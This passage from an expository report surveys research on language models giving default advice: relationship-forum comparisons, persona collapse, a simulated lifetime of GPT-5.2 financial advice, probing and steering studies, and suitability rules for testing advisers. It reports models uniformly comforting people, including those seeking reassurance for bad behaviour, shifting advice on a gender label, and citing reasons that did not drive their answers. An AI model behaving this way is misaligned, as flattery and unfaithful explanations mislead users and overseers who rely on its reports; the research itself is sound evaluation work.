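| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

van Nuenen concludes that the models have a ceiling on how directive they will be, regardless of how clear the situation is. The table supports a weaker claim. Every model's ratio rose on the high-agreement posts, by about half to two-thirds as much as the ratio for popular replies. The models did respond to the seriousness of the situation, though less than the forum did and from a lower starting point.

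Part of the wider gap on those posts comes from how van Nuenen selected them. A post qualified because its human replies used the language of leaving. The popular reply is one of those replies, so its ratio was almost certain to be high, while the models' advice played no part in the selection. Selecting posts another way, such as by having a domestic-abuse specialist read the original messages, would make the comparison fairer.

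Another comparison avoids this problem. Van Nuenen had the same four models classify each post by topic, and all four chose a category involving harm for 891 posts. On those posts, the models' average leave ratio was 0.39, compared with 0.64 for the popular replies. The models' average was 0.28 on posts where none of them chose a harm category. The models evidently detected that something was wrong in the 891 posts, so a failure to detect it can't explain why their leave ratio was lower than the replies'. GPT-5 showed a similar pattern on *MedEinst* when it mentioned the decisive fact but gave it too little weight.

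The leave ratio is a crude measure. "You don't have to leave" counts towards leaving, while "stay with a friend until you find a flat" counts against it. Models also often list several options, which adds words of both kinds. Two people compared 50 pairs of replies by hand. Whenever both saw a clear difference in how strongly the two replies favoured leaving, they agreed on which favoured it more. This makes the direction of the result credible, but a ratio half as high doesn't mean the models advised half as many people to leave.

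The models' use of therapeutic language, such as "boundaries" and "healing", is further evidence that their style doesn't change with the situation. They used it on every topic, even when someone asked how to split the rent with a partner who earned more, while the popular replies used a lot of it for some topics and almost none for others. Relative to its average, the rate of this language varied across topics about two and a half times as much in the popular replies as in the models' advice.

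### Whether votes are a sound standard

Votes measure how popular a reply is with readers, who don't have to live with the consequences. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) also used replies from Reddit, and warn in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* that votes can reward confidence, entertainment and sometimes cruelty. Van Nuenen chose the forum because its norms are unusually strong and therefore easy to measure, and doesn't claim that it is right either. Its members hear one side of the story and can't check whether the person has the money or a safe place to go.

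Members may agree even when a case is unclear. Posts about controlling behaviour make up 28% of the high-agreement set but 8% of all posts, while posts about cultural differences and complicated family conflicts rarely produce agreement. Van Nuenen suggests that members are most certain when a post fits a familiar story. If so, the human replies may also show some prior dominance, with "leave" as the default.

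These objections apply mainly to how strongly the forum favours leaving overall. The votes can't establish whether the right leave ratio for an average post is 0.58 or 0.30. They are a better guide to how advice should change between situations, because few people would dispute that it should favour leaving more strongly when a partner is violent than when he is untidy. An evaluator could check whether a model's advice changes in that direction without accepting the forum's verdict on any particular couple. The advice of all four models did, but whether it changed enough remains an open question.

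### One manner for every problem

An adviser also has to choose an approach. Someone in shock may need comfort, and someone making excuses may need to hear that they are in the wrong. Kumar and colleagues tested whether models vary their approach with the situation, using 1,280 Reddit posts from 14 kinds of discussion. They scored each reply on whether it soothes or challenges, and on whether it helps the person see the situation realistically and make their own decision. They used the two scores to sort the replies into five types, which they call *personas*.

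| Persona | What the reply does |
|---|---|
| Healer | Comforts, and helps the person think and choose |
| Stoic | Challenges, and helps the person think and choose |
| Technician | Gives neutral, practical guidance |
| Enabler | Comforts, but accepts unsupported claims or takes over the choice |
| Doomer | Challenges harshly and offers no way forward |

GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro wrote Healer replies to between 91.3% and 99.8% of the posts. Among the human replies, 46.2% were of this type. Kumar and colleagues call the narrowing *persona collapse*. They summarise it with the *effective number of personas*, where *p*ᵢ is the share of replies in each type:

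effective number = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

The score is 5 when five types of reply are equally common and 1 when all replies are of a single type. If 90% of replies are Healer and 10% are Technician, the score is exp(0.325), or 1.38. The three models scored between 1.01 and 1.45, while the human replies scored 3.87. GPT-5.4-nano assigned the types. When other models assigned them, the size of the gap changed, but the human replies always scored higher.

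The human score of 3.87 is a poor target. Two of the five reply types, enabling and needlessly harsh, are failures by definition, so an adviser who always replied constructively could score at most 3. The humans scored higher only because some of their replies were of these two types.

Persona collapse also differs from giving everyone the same recommendation, because a consistently gentle adviser could tell one person to leave a marriage and another to apologise to their spouse. But the result does show that these models seldom challenged anyone, and comforting someone who wants reassurance about behaving badly is the wrong approach.

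### Teaching a model when to challenge

Kumar and colleagues tried to fix this by training OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on the human replies in three different ways. The model's effective number of personas rose from 2.33 to between 4.08 and 4.40, at least as high as in the human replies. But the advice got worse. When the human reply was a constructive challenge, 57% to 68% of the trained models' replies were harsh and offered no way forward.

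They then asked 178 people with experience of giving advice to rank the replies. Each of the three imitating models beat the original in only about a quarter of the rankings, both for what the person would want to hear now and for what would help in the longer term. As with the even split in business strategy, more variety is an improvement only if the right people get the unusual answers.

A more successful method used the human replies to choose the approach but let the model supply the words:

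1. From each post and its human reply, generate a rationale that could explain why someone would answer that way.
2. Have OLMo write six replies of its own, three with the rationale and three without.
3. Keep the reply whose approach is closest to that of the human reply, and train the model to produce it from the post alone.
4. Train the model further by having it write eight replies to each post and rewarding those that a judge model scores highly for qualities such as tone, truthfulness and lack of harm. The judge does not see the human reply.

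Kumar and colleagues compared 13 training methods, and this method gave the best combination of a fitting approach and good advice. They measured challenges separately on posts that a judge model labeled as warranting a challenge and on posts that it did not, so a model couldn't do well by challenging everyone. The model trained with this method challenged people in 51.0% of the first group and 6.4% of the second. The imitating models challenged people slightly more often in the first group (52.6% to 55.5%), but about twice as often in the second (11.5% to 14.5%).

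Human raters saw a smaller improvement. In a second study, 159 people ranked the repaired model above the original 56.3% of the time for longer-term help, and about half the time for immediate preference. They also rated its replies as slightly more harmful than the original's, by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale, whereas the judge models had rated them less harmful. The judge models' ratings alone would not have revealed this possible drawback of making the model more willing to challenge people. The raters assessed advice to strangers, so the study can't show whether the people who wrote the posts would have been better off.

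### Questions that people wrote themselves

The most detailed evidence that language models don't simply give the same advice regardless of the situation comes from personal finance. Researchers usually write the questions in such tests themselves, as Ross and Lo did for their invented clients. For a July 2026 study, Choukhmane and colleagues instead had US adults each write three messages to a language model, describing their finances, asking how much to spend and asking how to invest. After quality checks, they kept the messages of 952 people. Most messages were short. The financial descriptions averaged 43 words, and only 34% mentioned a dollar amount.

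The researchers wanted to know what would happen to someone who followed the advice for life, so they simulated 1,000 people from the age of 22. For each year of a simulated person's life, they took these steps:

1. Pick at random a set of messages by someone of similar age, income and employment status.
2. Replace the figures in the messages with the simulated person's own, so that "I have around 80000 saved" might become "I have around 24380 saved".
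3. Send the messages to GPT-5.2 and have a second model, GPT-5 Mini, turn the advice into dollar amounts.
4. Draw that year's investment returns, pay changes and any job loss at random, and move on to the next year.

Because step 1 is random, similar simulated people received advice based on different messages, so the researchers could estimate how the topics in a message affected the advice. When a message mentioned inflation, recession or the economy in general, GPT-5.2 recommended saving about 4 percentage points more of the person's income and holding about 2 points less in stocks. When a message mentioned financial hardship, the recommended saving rate fell by about 10 points and the stock share by about 1. Both responses make sense, since uncertainty is a reason to save more and people who are struggling to pay their bills need the money now.

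These estimates are less precise than those from a counterfactual pair. People who mention hardship probably write differently in other ways too, and the researchers could adjust only for other topics their keyword search recognised. The random draw rules out differences in the simulated person's circumstances as an explanation, but differences in the rest of the message remain a possible one.

The study also shows that a default can be useful. GPT-5.2 discussed having accessible cash in 84% of its answers, usually by recommending an emergency fund, although only 6% of participants had raised the subject. More than a fifth of participants in every age group had less than $10,000 in financial wealth, so the advice suits many of the people who received it, even though its sameness makes it look like trendslop. In the simulation, nearly everyone who followed the advice had more than $10,000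 in savings by age 30.

### Simple rules and a lost job

GPT-5.2's advice followed individual circumstances less closely in its exact amounts. In the simulation, 31% of recommended saving rates were multiples of 10%. Over 98% of recommended withdrawals in retirement were at or below 4% of the person's assets, in line with a popular rule of thumb. Part of this pattern came from translating the advice into dollar amounts. When the researchers gave GPT-5.2 the person's full finances and asked for numbers directly, the shares fell to 18.7% and 92.4%.

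Round numbers do little harm, because someone who should save 11% loses very little by saving 10%. The withdrawal rule matters more. Choukhmane and colleagues compared the advice with an economic model that calculates the best lifetime plan for a person, and almost nobody following that plan withdraws so little. However, the economic model ignores any wish to pass money on to children, which would be a good reason to spend more slowly.

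Job loss produced a clearer failure. Income in the simulation fell by roughly half, and GPT-5.2 recommended cutting spending by a similar percentage, even when the person had enough savings to replace some of the lost income. In the economic model, spending barely falls, because covering such a gap is one of the main purposes of savings. Some extra caution is defensible, since a person who has just lost a job doesn't know how long the search will take, but GPT-5.2's recommendations still gave savings very little weight.

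The participants' short messages don't fully explain the response to job loss, because adding the person's full finances left it nearly unchanged. Spending fell less, and for a shorter time, when the researchers used their own prompt, which also set out economic assumptions and told the model to act as a professional adviser trained in planning over a lifetime. GPT-5.2 seems able to make better use of savings than it does by default, but the experiment doesn't show which part of the longer prompt helped.

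A third weakness, which no prompt fixed, was that GPT-5.2 rarely recommended selling stocks to bring a portfolio back to its intended mix. If stocks do well, their share of a portfolio grows by itself, perhaps from 60% to 66%, and an investor who still wants 60% has to sell some. The model's recommended stock share moved almost one-for-one with the market's effect on the portfolio, about twice as closely as an earlier study found for real households. The model tended to explain where to put new savings and leave existing investments alone.

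Choukhmane and colleagues repeated the main analysis with Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra, and both showed the same strengths and weaknesses.

### Separating the question from the answer

GPT-5.2 recommended putting less into stocks in response to the women's messages than to the men's. Women may have asked for different things, or the model may have answered the same request differently when the message indicated that a woman was asking. Choukhmane and colleagues call the first explanation *demand* and the second *supply*.

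To separate them, they took the 83% of participants whose messages didn't reveal their gender and added either "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. A message by a woman could therefore carry either label. They then fitted an equation to the recommended change in the share held in diversified stock funds:

change = *β*_D × (a woman wrote the message) + *β*_S × (the label says "woman") + group average + error

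The groups contain simulated people of similar age, income and employment status. The estimates were −0.96 percentage points for *β*_D and −0.54 for *β*_S. The table shows the differences the equation implies relative to a message written by a man and labeled as a man's.

| Who wrote the message | Label "I am a man" | Label "I am a woman" |
|---|---|---|
| A man | 0 | −0.54 |
| A woman | −0.96 | −1.50 |

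About two-thirds of the total 1.50-point difference therefore comes from what people wrote, and a third from how the model treated the label. Since both versions contain an added sentence, extra text alone can't explain the label's effect. The equation assumes that the label matters equally for messages by men and by women, so the bottom right figure is the sum of the other two.

Labels for race had no detectable effect on the stock share. Choukhmane and colleagues caution that a developer's safeguards against discrimination would probably catch a sentence such as "I am Black", so a name or a dialect might still influence the advice.

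The supply effect is easier to judge than the demand effect. Gender is at best a weak clue to how much risk someone wants to take, and a good adviser would ask them about it. The demand effect is partly legitimate, because advice should reflect what people want, and the men wrote more about stocks while the women wrote more about debt and safe places to keep money.

Differences in advice are harder to defend when the messages differ because of what people know. The researchers also ran the simulation using only messages written by people who had got at least one of five basic finance questions wrong. Average wealth at 60 was $46,000 (4.1%) lower than with messages from people who had answered all five correctly, mainly because GPT-5.2 recommended fewer stocks. The simulated people had the same pay, careers and market returns in both runs. Less wealth isn't always a worse outcome, since stocks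 carry more risk, but nothing in the simulated people's circumstances justified the difference. GPT-5.2 was responding to how people described their situation, and people who knew less about investing wrote messages that gave less reason to recommend stocks.

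## Why models fall back on default answers

Suppose a model can state the five-year rule for tetanus shots but advises against a shot for the garden-fork wound whether the last dose was three or eight years ago. The remedy depends on the cause. The model may not have encoded the date, so its internal state doesn't distinguish the two cases. It may have encoded the date but not used it to choose the advice. Or the longer gap may have made a recommendation for the shot more likely, but not by enough to overcome a learned default.

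### Experiments that separate the explanations

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called *activations*. Researchers can train a *probe*, a simple classifier, to read a fact from those numbers. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) uses a strict test for whether a model encodes the answer that the evidence supports. The probe must recover that answer for the original case and the opposite answer for its counterfactual twin, while two control probes must do no better than chance.

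| Explanation | Can a probe read the fact? | Do the answer probabilities move when the fact changes? |
|---|---|---|
| The model misses the fact | No | No |
| It registers the fact but doesn't use it | Yes | No |
| It uses the fact, but the default outweighs it | Yes | Yes, but too little to change the advice |

A tester can identify the last case from the outputs alone. Suppose the eight-year date adds 2 to the log-odds of recommending a shot. If the default log-odds are −3 (a 5% probability), the date raises them to −1 (27%), and the advice is still no. With a weaker default of −1, the same date raises them to +1 (73%), and the advice changes to yes.

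Researchers need access to a model's activations to tell whether it failed to encode a fact or encoded it without using it. A successful probe shows only that the activations contain the fact, so researchers also *steer* the model by altering the activations that carry the fact and checking whether the answer changes.

### Information that a model has but doesn't act on

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave the small open model Qwen 2.5 7B 400 patient cases, 144 of which described a hazard. The model flagged 65 of the hazards (45%). But a probe of its activations ranked hazardous cases above harmless ones in 98% of comparisons.

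Those figures overstate the gap. The researchers detected warnings by searching for keywords, and a better search raised the model's score from 45% to 73%. The probe's task may also have been easier than intended, because a physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patient messages. A probe that detected only where a case came from would rank a hazard above a harmless case about 83% of the time, counting ties as half.

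The most successful steering method fixed only 19 of the 79 missed hazards and made the model miss 4 of the 65 it had detected. Either the model makes little use of what the probe detects, or the researchers altered the wrong part of the activations.

The same ambiguity affects an experiment closer to financial advice. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) asked Gemma 3 4B to choose a wager and a level of risk after a gain or loss that was either still on paper or already realised. A probe could distinguish the two cases, but steering the model towards either one did not change its typical choice. Similar steering also barely changed the model's answer when they asked it directly whether the outcome was realised, so the steering may have been too weak to show whether the model uses this information.

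### When a common answer wins

In some puzzles, a model gives a default answer that contradicts what it has already worked out. In one, Llama 3 8B had to decode "jogjefm" by moving each letter back one place in the alphabet. It listed the correct letters, i-n-f-i-d-e-l, but then answered "infield".

In April 2025, Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues studied this failure in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, using three tasks: counting repeated letters, decoding words, and forming acronyms. The model tended to give common answers in all three. When counting, for example, it did well if the correct count was a multiple of ten but got most other counts wrong. The researchers tried both adding "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt and *fine-tuning*, a short period of extra training.

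| Version of Llama 3 8B | Counting | Decoding | Acronyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 11.5% | 31.9% | 12.8% |
| With the added instruction | 49.2% | 34.5% | 46.3% |
| Fine-tuned throughout | 37.5% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Fine-tuned in the best single layer | 72.3% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

The instruction doesn't help with counting, so the jump from 11.5% to 49.2% suggests that the model already had much of the information it needed. The instruction barely helped with decoding, though. Fine-tuning a single layer worked much better than the instruction on all three tasks. None of the test answers appeared in the training examples, so the model couldn't have memorised them.

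Fine-tuning also helped less on two tasks where no answer is especially common, including three-digit multiplication. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning mainly removed the influence of the default, which is plausible, though the thousands of practice examples may also have taught the model some of the skill. Probes scored close to 0% on answers they had not seen in training, so the model probably could work out the answer but did not already hold it in a form that a simple classifier could read.

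These results make it more plausible that when GPT-5 mentioned the decisive fact on *MedEinst* but kept the old diagnosis, a default had outweighed that fact. But they are a poor guide to fixing advice. A model can safely ignore how common the word "infield" is, because that doesn't affect what a code means. In medicine, prior knowledge includes how common each disease is and the five-year rule itself, and a model told not to rely on it would give worse advice if it obeyed. The fine-tuning also needed one right answer for every example, which most questions about strategy or investing don't have.

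### Measuring how strongly context moves an answer

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, introduced two measures of how far information in the prompt shifts a model's answers. The *persuasion score* applies to one piece of context, *c*:

persuasion(*c*) = Σ *p*(*a*|*c*) ln[*p*(*a*|*c*)/*p*(*a*)]

The sum is over the possible answers *a*, where *p*(*a*|*c*) is the probability of an answer given context *c*, and *p*(*a*) is its average probability over all the contexts. The *susceptibility score* is the average persuasion score. It equals the mutual information between context and answer, which is how much knowing the context reduces uncertainty about the model's answer. Because the logarithms are natural, the unit is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits.

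Suppose the two vaccination dates are equally common and a model recommends a shot 10% of the time for the three-year date and 90% for the eight-year date. The average is 50%, and each date has the same persuasion score:

0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368

| Model | Recommends a shot, three years | Recommends a shot, eight years | Susceptibility (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule | 10% | 90% | 0.368 |
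| Mostly keeps its default | 80% | 90% | 0.010 |
| Reverses the rule | 90% | 10% | 0.368 |

The highest possible susceptibility score with two equally common contexts is 0.693. In this case, susceptibility equals the Jensen-Shannon divergence used with control edits, apart from the unit, but susceptibility can also be computed for more than two contexts.

The last row shows that the score measures influence, not whether the influence is right. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) addressed this with a *targeted persuasion score*, which measures how far a context moves the answers towards a chosen target. For the garden-fork case, a tester could make the CDC's recommendation the target.

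Du and colleagues applied their scores to Pythia, a family of older research models, using factual questions on 122 topics. When the questions were open-ended, context swayed the 6.9-billion-parameter model's answers significantly less for real people and places than for invented ones on 73 of the topics. Susceptibility was also lower when a name and its correct answer appeared together more often in the training text, but the correlation was only −0.23. Familiarity seems to strengthen a default, though how often a fact appears in the training text predicts little of the variation in susceptibility.

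### Adjusting reliance on the prompt

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) later looked for the part of a model that determines whether it follows the prompt or its memory. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, they gave models a false statement, such as "The capital of France is London", with an instruction either to rely on it or to ignore it. They then copied activations from a run with one instruction to a run with the other, layer by layer, to find which layers switched the answer between London and Paris.

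Researchers could control the choice in Llama 3.1 8B with a single number, the position of the activations along one direction in one layer. When they set this number by hand instead of giving a written instruction, a version fine-tuned for the task gave both correct answers for 83% of pairs, compared with 95% with the written instruction. The same direction worked for 73% of pairs in the standard version, which had no training on the task. The researchers also found similar directions in models from two other developers.

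Two studies from autumn 2026 differ on how general such a direction is. In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) learned a direction in each of four small models from simple factual conflicts. Steering along it raised the share of answers that followed the prompt by 5.5 to 19.3 percentage points. The increase was larger than with Minder and colleagues' method in every comparison. Steering also improved the models' use of retrieved documents, past conversations and explicit rules.

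Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, point out that successfully steering a model along a direction doesn't show that the unaltered model relies on that direction. They compared prompts stating that grass is "definitely purple" with prompts calling this an unverified rumour, and the models followed the confident version more often. The researchers then swapped the values that the two prompts naturally produced along a direction linked to the claim's authority, rather than adding an artificial push. This reproduced 68% of the difference between the two prompts in Qwen2.5-7B, 56% in Llama 3.1 8B and 30% in OLMo-2-7B, while swaps along random directions had almost no effect.

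So these models do use the information, but the direction transferred poorly to other kinds of question. On questions about what objects are made of, a direction learned from colour questions closed 9% of the gap, compared with 57% for one learned from the same kind of question. The two studies may be compatible, because a strong enough push can change behaviour on many tasks without acting on what the model normally uses. Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues also tried Minder and colleagues' direction on their own puzzles, and accuracy fell to 9.5% for counting and 3.9% for acronyms.

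Advice usually requires both the prompt and the model's memory, but most of this research treats them as competing sources. In the tetanus case, the model needs the date from the prompt and the rule from memory. Minder and colleagues found that their method worked best when the model could copy the answer from the prompt, but people asking for advice rarely include the answer in their question. Making a model rely more on the prompt could also make it defer more to a user's unsupported opinions, since Shapira and colleagues found that the two tendencies rise and fall together.

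### What training contributes

The simplest explanation for default answers is that models repeat what people write most often. McBride (2026) argues in *Mean Articulation Machines* that a language model expresses the "center of gravity" of the relevant training text and seldom produces rare ideas. This could explain why models recommend fashionable strategies to almost every company, but the argument is conceptual and McBride did not test it on advice. The measured effects of frequency come from simpler tasks, such as the counting puzzle and the factual questions put to Pythia.

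Some defaults have a more specific source. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno traced an open model's habit of writing about a lighthouse and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its *post-training* data, which is used to turn a model trained on general text into an assistant. Researchers could search for the origin of a default recommendation in the same way if the developer had published the training data.

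In post-training, human raters also compare replies, and the model learns from these comparisons which replies people prefer. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports earlier evidence that raters tend to prefer replies that were more likely under the original model, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Training on such preferences would make typical answers even more common.

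As a simplified example, suppose the training squares the probabilities of two possible recommendations and rescales them to add up to 100%. A default with a probability of 80% then rises to 94%. If a decisive fact had already cut the default to 55%, training would raise it to 60%. But if the fact had cut it to 20%, training would lower it further, to 6%. A preference for typical replies therefore makes advice less varied without necessarily making it less responsive. It strengthens prior dominance only when the default is still the more likely recommendation after the model has taken the fact into account.

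The evidence on variety is also mixed. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites work by Liu, who found that training on preferences reduced the variety of answers, while the preceding stage preserved it. After preference training, the answers to between 40% and 79% of the questions in a truthfulness test all meant the same thing for each question, which is not a fault if the shared answer is true. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a clearer failure, in which models chose the same option in more than 94% of calls although the prompts required an even spread. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that some models give answers that are too varied, so the loss of variety is not inevitable.

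A third possible cause is the *reward model*, which learns from the raters' choices and then scores replies during training. If its scores depended little on the question, it would favor advice that sounds good in general. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) found that deleting the question generally changed a worked solution's score less than deleting steps from the solution did. But a worked solution often reveals what the question was, so a reward model could still evaluate it without seeing the question.

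In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) describe a more direct check, which scores the same reply under its own prompt and under mismatched ones. Even a large drop in the score would be only limited evidence that advice responds to the situation described. A reply about tetanus clearly doesn't fit a question about mortgages, but tetanus advice that overlooks the date of the last dose still looks relevant. A better test would score the same recommendation under both versions of a counterfactual pair.

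The usual way of training reward models may also give them little reason to learn such distinctions. Under the standard *Bradley–Terry* method, the model learns only from differences in score between replies to the same prompt:

probability that raters prefer *A* to *B* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

Here *r*_A and *r*_B are the scores of the two replies. If both replies make the default recommendation, comparing them gives no information about whether the facts called for something else. If the default is right in nine cases out of ten, a reward model that always scores it higher will match careful raters' choices most of the time. This is a conjecture about advice, and none of these studies measured it.

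### Why stated reasons are weak evidence

A model can mention every fact in a user's message without using any of them to choose its advice. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) tested how closely the reasons models give match the information that measurably affects their answers. Their paper, *Walk the Talk?*, used 30 medical exam questions about patients and three models from 2024 or earlier. They had GPT-4o remove one piece of information at a time from each question, collected 50 answers to every version, and measured how much the answers shifted. They then compared each shift with how often the model's explanations cited that information.

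A perfect match would give a correlation of 1. The estimates were 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With so few questions, the estimates are too uncertain to rank the models, but none of the three reliably explained what had changed its answers.

One question asked the models to choose a long-term treatment for a 19-year-old who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, insisted she was fat and refused hospital meals. The table shows Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results for three of the facts. An effect of zero means that removing the information made no difference.

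| Information about the patient | Measured effect on the answer (nats) | How often the explanation cited it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

The model's explanations never mentioned the information that most affected its answer. The experiment had no matched paraphrases as controls, so part of that effect could come from the change in wording. The wording change would not explain why the model always cited the vital signs, which had little effect on its answer.

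A model's explanation of its advice can be useful even when it doesn't describe what caused the advice. A patient can check whether the vital signs support the treatment, and a client can check the arithmetic behind a portfolio. But the explanation "because your last dose was eight years ago" doesn't show that the model would have given different advice if the last dose had been three years ago.

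## Testing a model before it is used as an adviser

Because a model's explanations are weak evidence of how it uses the facts, an organisation has to test the advice directly before offering it to clients or patients. How demanding the test should be depends partly on who would be harmed by bad advice.

### Who pays when advice follows a default

A default recommendation does more harm the further a person's circumstances are from the typical case. Suppose a model advises everyone to hold 60% in stocks, and stocks then fall by 30%. One client has $50,000 for retirement and should have held 70%. She loses $9,000 instead of $10,500, and the ten-point difference will probably reduce her savings' growth only a little over several decades. Another client has $50,000 for a house he is buying next year and should have held 10%. He loses $9,000 instead of $1,500 and has no time to recover.

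A default can also harm a whole group if many advisers share one model. Suppose three banks each give bad advice to 10% of clients who have just lost their jobs. If the banks' errors are independent, a client who consults all three has a 2.8% chance of getting bad advice from at least two of them. If all three use a model that makes the same errors for the same clients, the chance is 10%, and consulting another of the banks doesn't help. Each bank's error rate is 10% in both cases, so no bank could discover the problem by testing only its own adviser.

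The evidence for shared errors is indirect. Ross and Lo found that a single model's portfolios for different clients overlapped, and the business-strategy experiments found that competing models favoured the same options. Neither study followed the clients of several firms that shared a model.

Most evidence about individual clients also covers only the recommendation. Bakshi and colleagues, for example, measured changes in advice but not harm to clients. Two other studies came closer to measuring harm. Takayanagi and colleagues found that volunteers ranked stocks badly after an adviser misunderstood them, but the volunteers were playing a role. Choukhmane and colleagues simulated lifetime wealth, so no real people lost money.

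### What the rules for investment advice require

Financial regulators already require *suitability*, which means that advice must fit the client's circumstances and aims. In the US, eCFR's *Regulation best interest*, current to August 2026, requires a broker to have a reasonable basis to believe that a recommendation could be in the best interest of at least some retail customers, and that it is in the best interest of the particular customer. A default recommendation can easily meet the first requirement without meeting the second.

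The second judgement has to rest on the customer's investment profile, which includes age, other investments, financial situation, tax status, objectives, experience, timeline, need for accessible cash, risk tolerance and anything else the customer discloses. The rule sets no minimum weight for each fact, and a crude method can still produce a suitable portfolio for many clients, so Ross and Lo go too far when they argue that a recommendation dominated by one input is unsuitable by the legal standard. But a broker who relied on such a method would have trouble showing a reasonable basis for recommending the portfolio to a client whose other circumstances were unusual.

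Almazora (2026), in *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus*, reports that US Securities and Exchange Commission examiners will check whether a product's risks, costs and time horizon fit the client's profile. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, covered generative AI in its annual report of December 2025. According to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), FINRA reminded firms that their existing obligations still apply and described what it expects of their governance, testing and monitoring.

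MiFID II is the EU's main law on investment services. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) lists relevant client facts in its *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023), such as job security, a child approaching university age or a planned property purchase. ESMA wants firms deciding what information they need to consider how a significant change in that information could affect the suitability assessment. The reasoning is similar to that behind a counterfactual pair, although ESMA applies it to collecting information rather than to testing a model.

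ESMA's *On the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) extends existing duties to AI. Firms need controls that match recommendations to the client's finances, aims and knowledge, and they should test riskier tools more rigorously. ESMA also expects firms to control employees' use of outside tools such as ChatGPT, whether or not management has approved them. Under the UK version of the EU rules, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Assessment of suitability and suitability reports*, the investment firm remains responsible for assessing suitability when an automated system gives the advice.

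Neither Regulation Best Interest nor ESMA's statement on AI requires counterfactual pairs, a maximum flip rate or a retest of the same client. Bakshi and colleagues propose that a suitability assessment should report how much the recommendation would change if the client answered again, but they don't claim that current rules require this. Regulation Best Interest applies only to brokers, dealers and people associated with them, so it doesn't cover advice from a general chatbot unless a broker or dealer is making the recommendation.

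### The rules for clinical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance issued on 29 January, explains which decision-support software falls outside the definition of a device. The software has to meet all four of these criteria:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
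- It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
- It supports the decisions of a health professional rather than a patient.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

Software that makes recommendations to patients therefore meets the definition of a device, although the FDA does not enforce the device requirements for some lower-risk products. A language model for clinicians may fall outside the definition. At a public briefing in March 2026, transcribed in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that such a model may meet the fourth criterion if it sufficiently enables clinicians to review the basis for its recommendations. He added that the FDA has no specific advice on which usability tests would show this.

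The fourth criterion is meant to limit *automation bias*, people's tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. To help clinicians judge a recommendation, the FDA suggests that developers flag missing information and disclose the patient groups for whom the software's performance is untested or varies widely.

The FDA's recommendations for the fourth criterion are sensible, but they don't include a test of whether the software's advice responds to the patient's facts. One FDA example is software that suggests an antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. If a model suggested the same drug for almost everyone, changing the patient's previous antibiotics and running the case again could expose the fault.

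### Deciding what should change the advice

Suppose a credit union wants a language model to recommend one of three portfolios, with 20%, 50% or 80% in stocks, to members who describe their finances in a chat. The model can also ask a question or refer the member to a human adviser.

Before anyone tests the model, several experienced advisers independently list the facts that must change the recommendation and the details that must not. The regulators' lists of client facts are a good starting point. The advisers then compare their lists and keep only the items they agree on, so the test cases will probably have to be fairly extreme.

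Here is part of the resulting list. In every original case, the member can tolerate large losses, has a secure income and other savings, and won't need the money for 25 years, so the advisers agree on 80% in stocks.

| Change to the case | Correct response |
|---|---|
| The member needs the money within a year | 20% in stocks |
| The member has lost their job and is living on these savings | 20% in stocks |
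| The member has no other emergency savings | 20% in stocks |
| The member will not accept any loss | 20% in stocks |
| The member has a different first name | No change |
| The member mentions that a friend uses the same credit union | No change |

The first row also tests a combination of facts, because the member still has an aggressive attitude to risk.

### How many pairs the test needs

The testers should start with members' real messages, with identifying details removed, because models may respond better to a tidy list of facts than to the same facts in ordinary prose.

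The number of pairs depends on how precise the result has to be. Suppose the credit union expects irrelevant details to change the recommendation in about 15% of pairs, and wants to estimate that flip rate to within five percentage points. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval is:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

Here *p* is the expected flip rate and *m* is the margin of error. The constant 1.96 is the number of standard errors on each side of the estimate.

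*n* = 3.84 × 0.15 × 0.85 / 0.05² ≈ 196

If the credit union had no idea what flip rate to expect, it could assume 50%, which requires the most pairs, 385.

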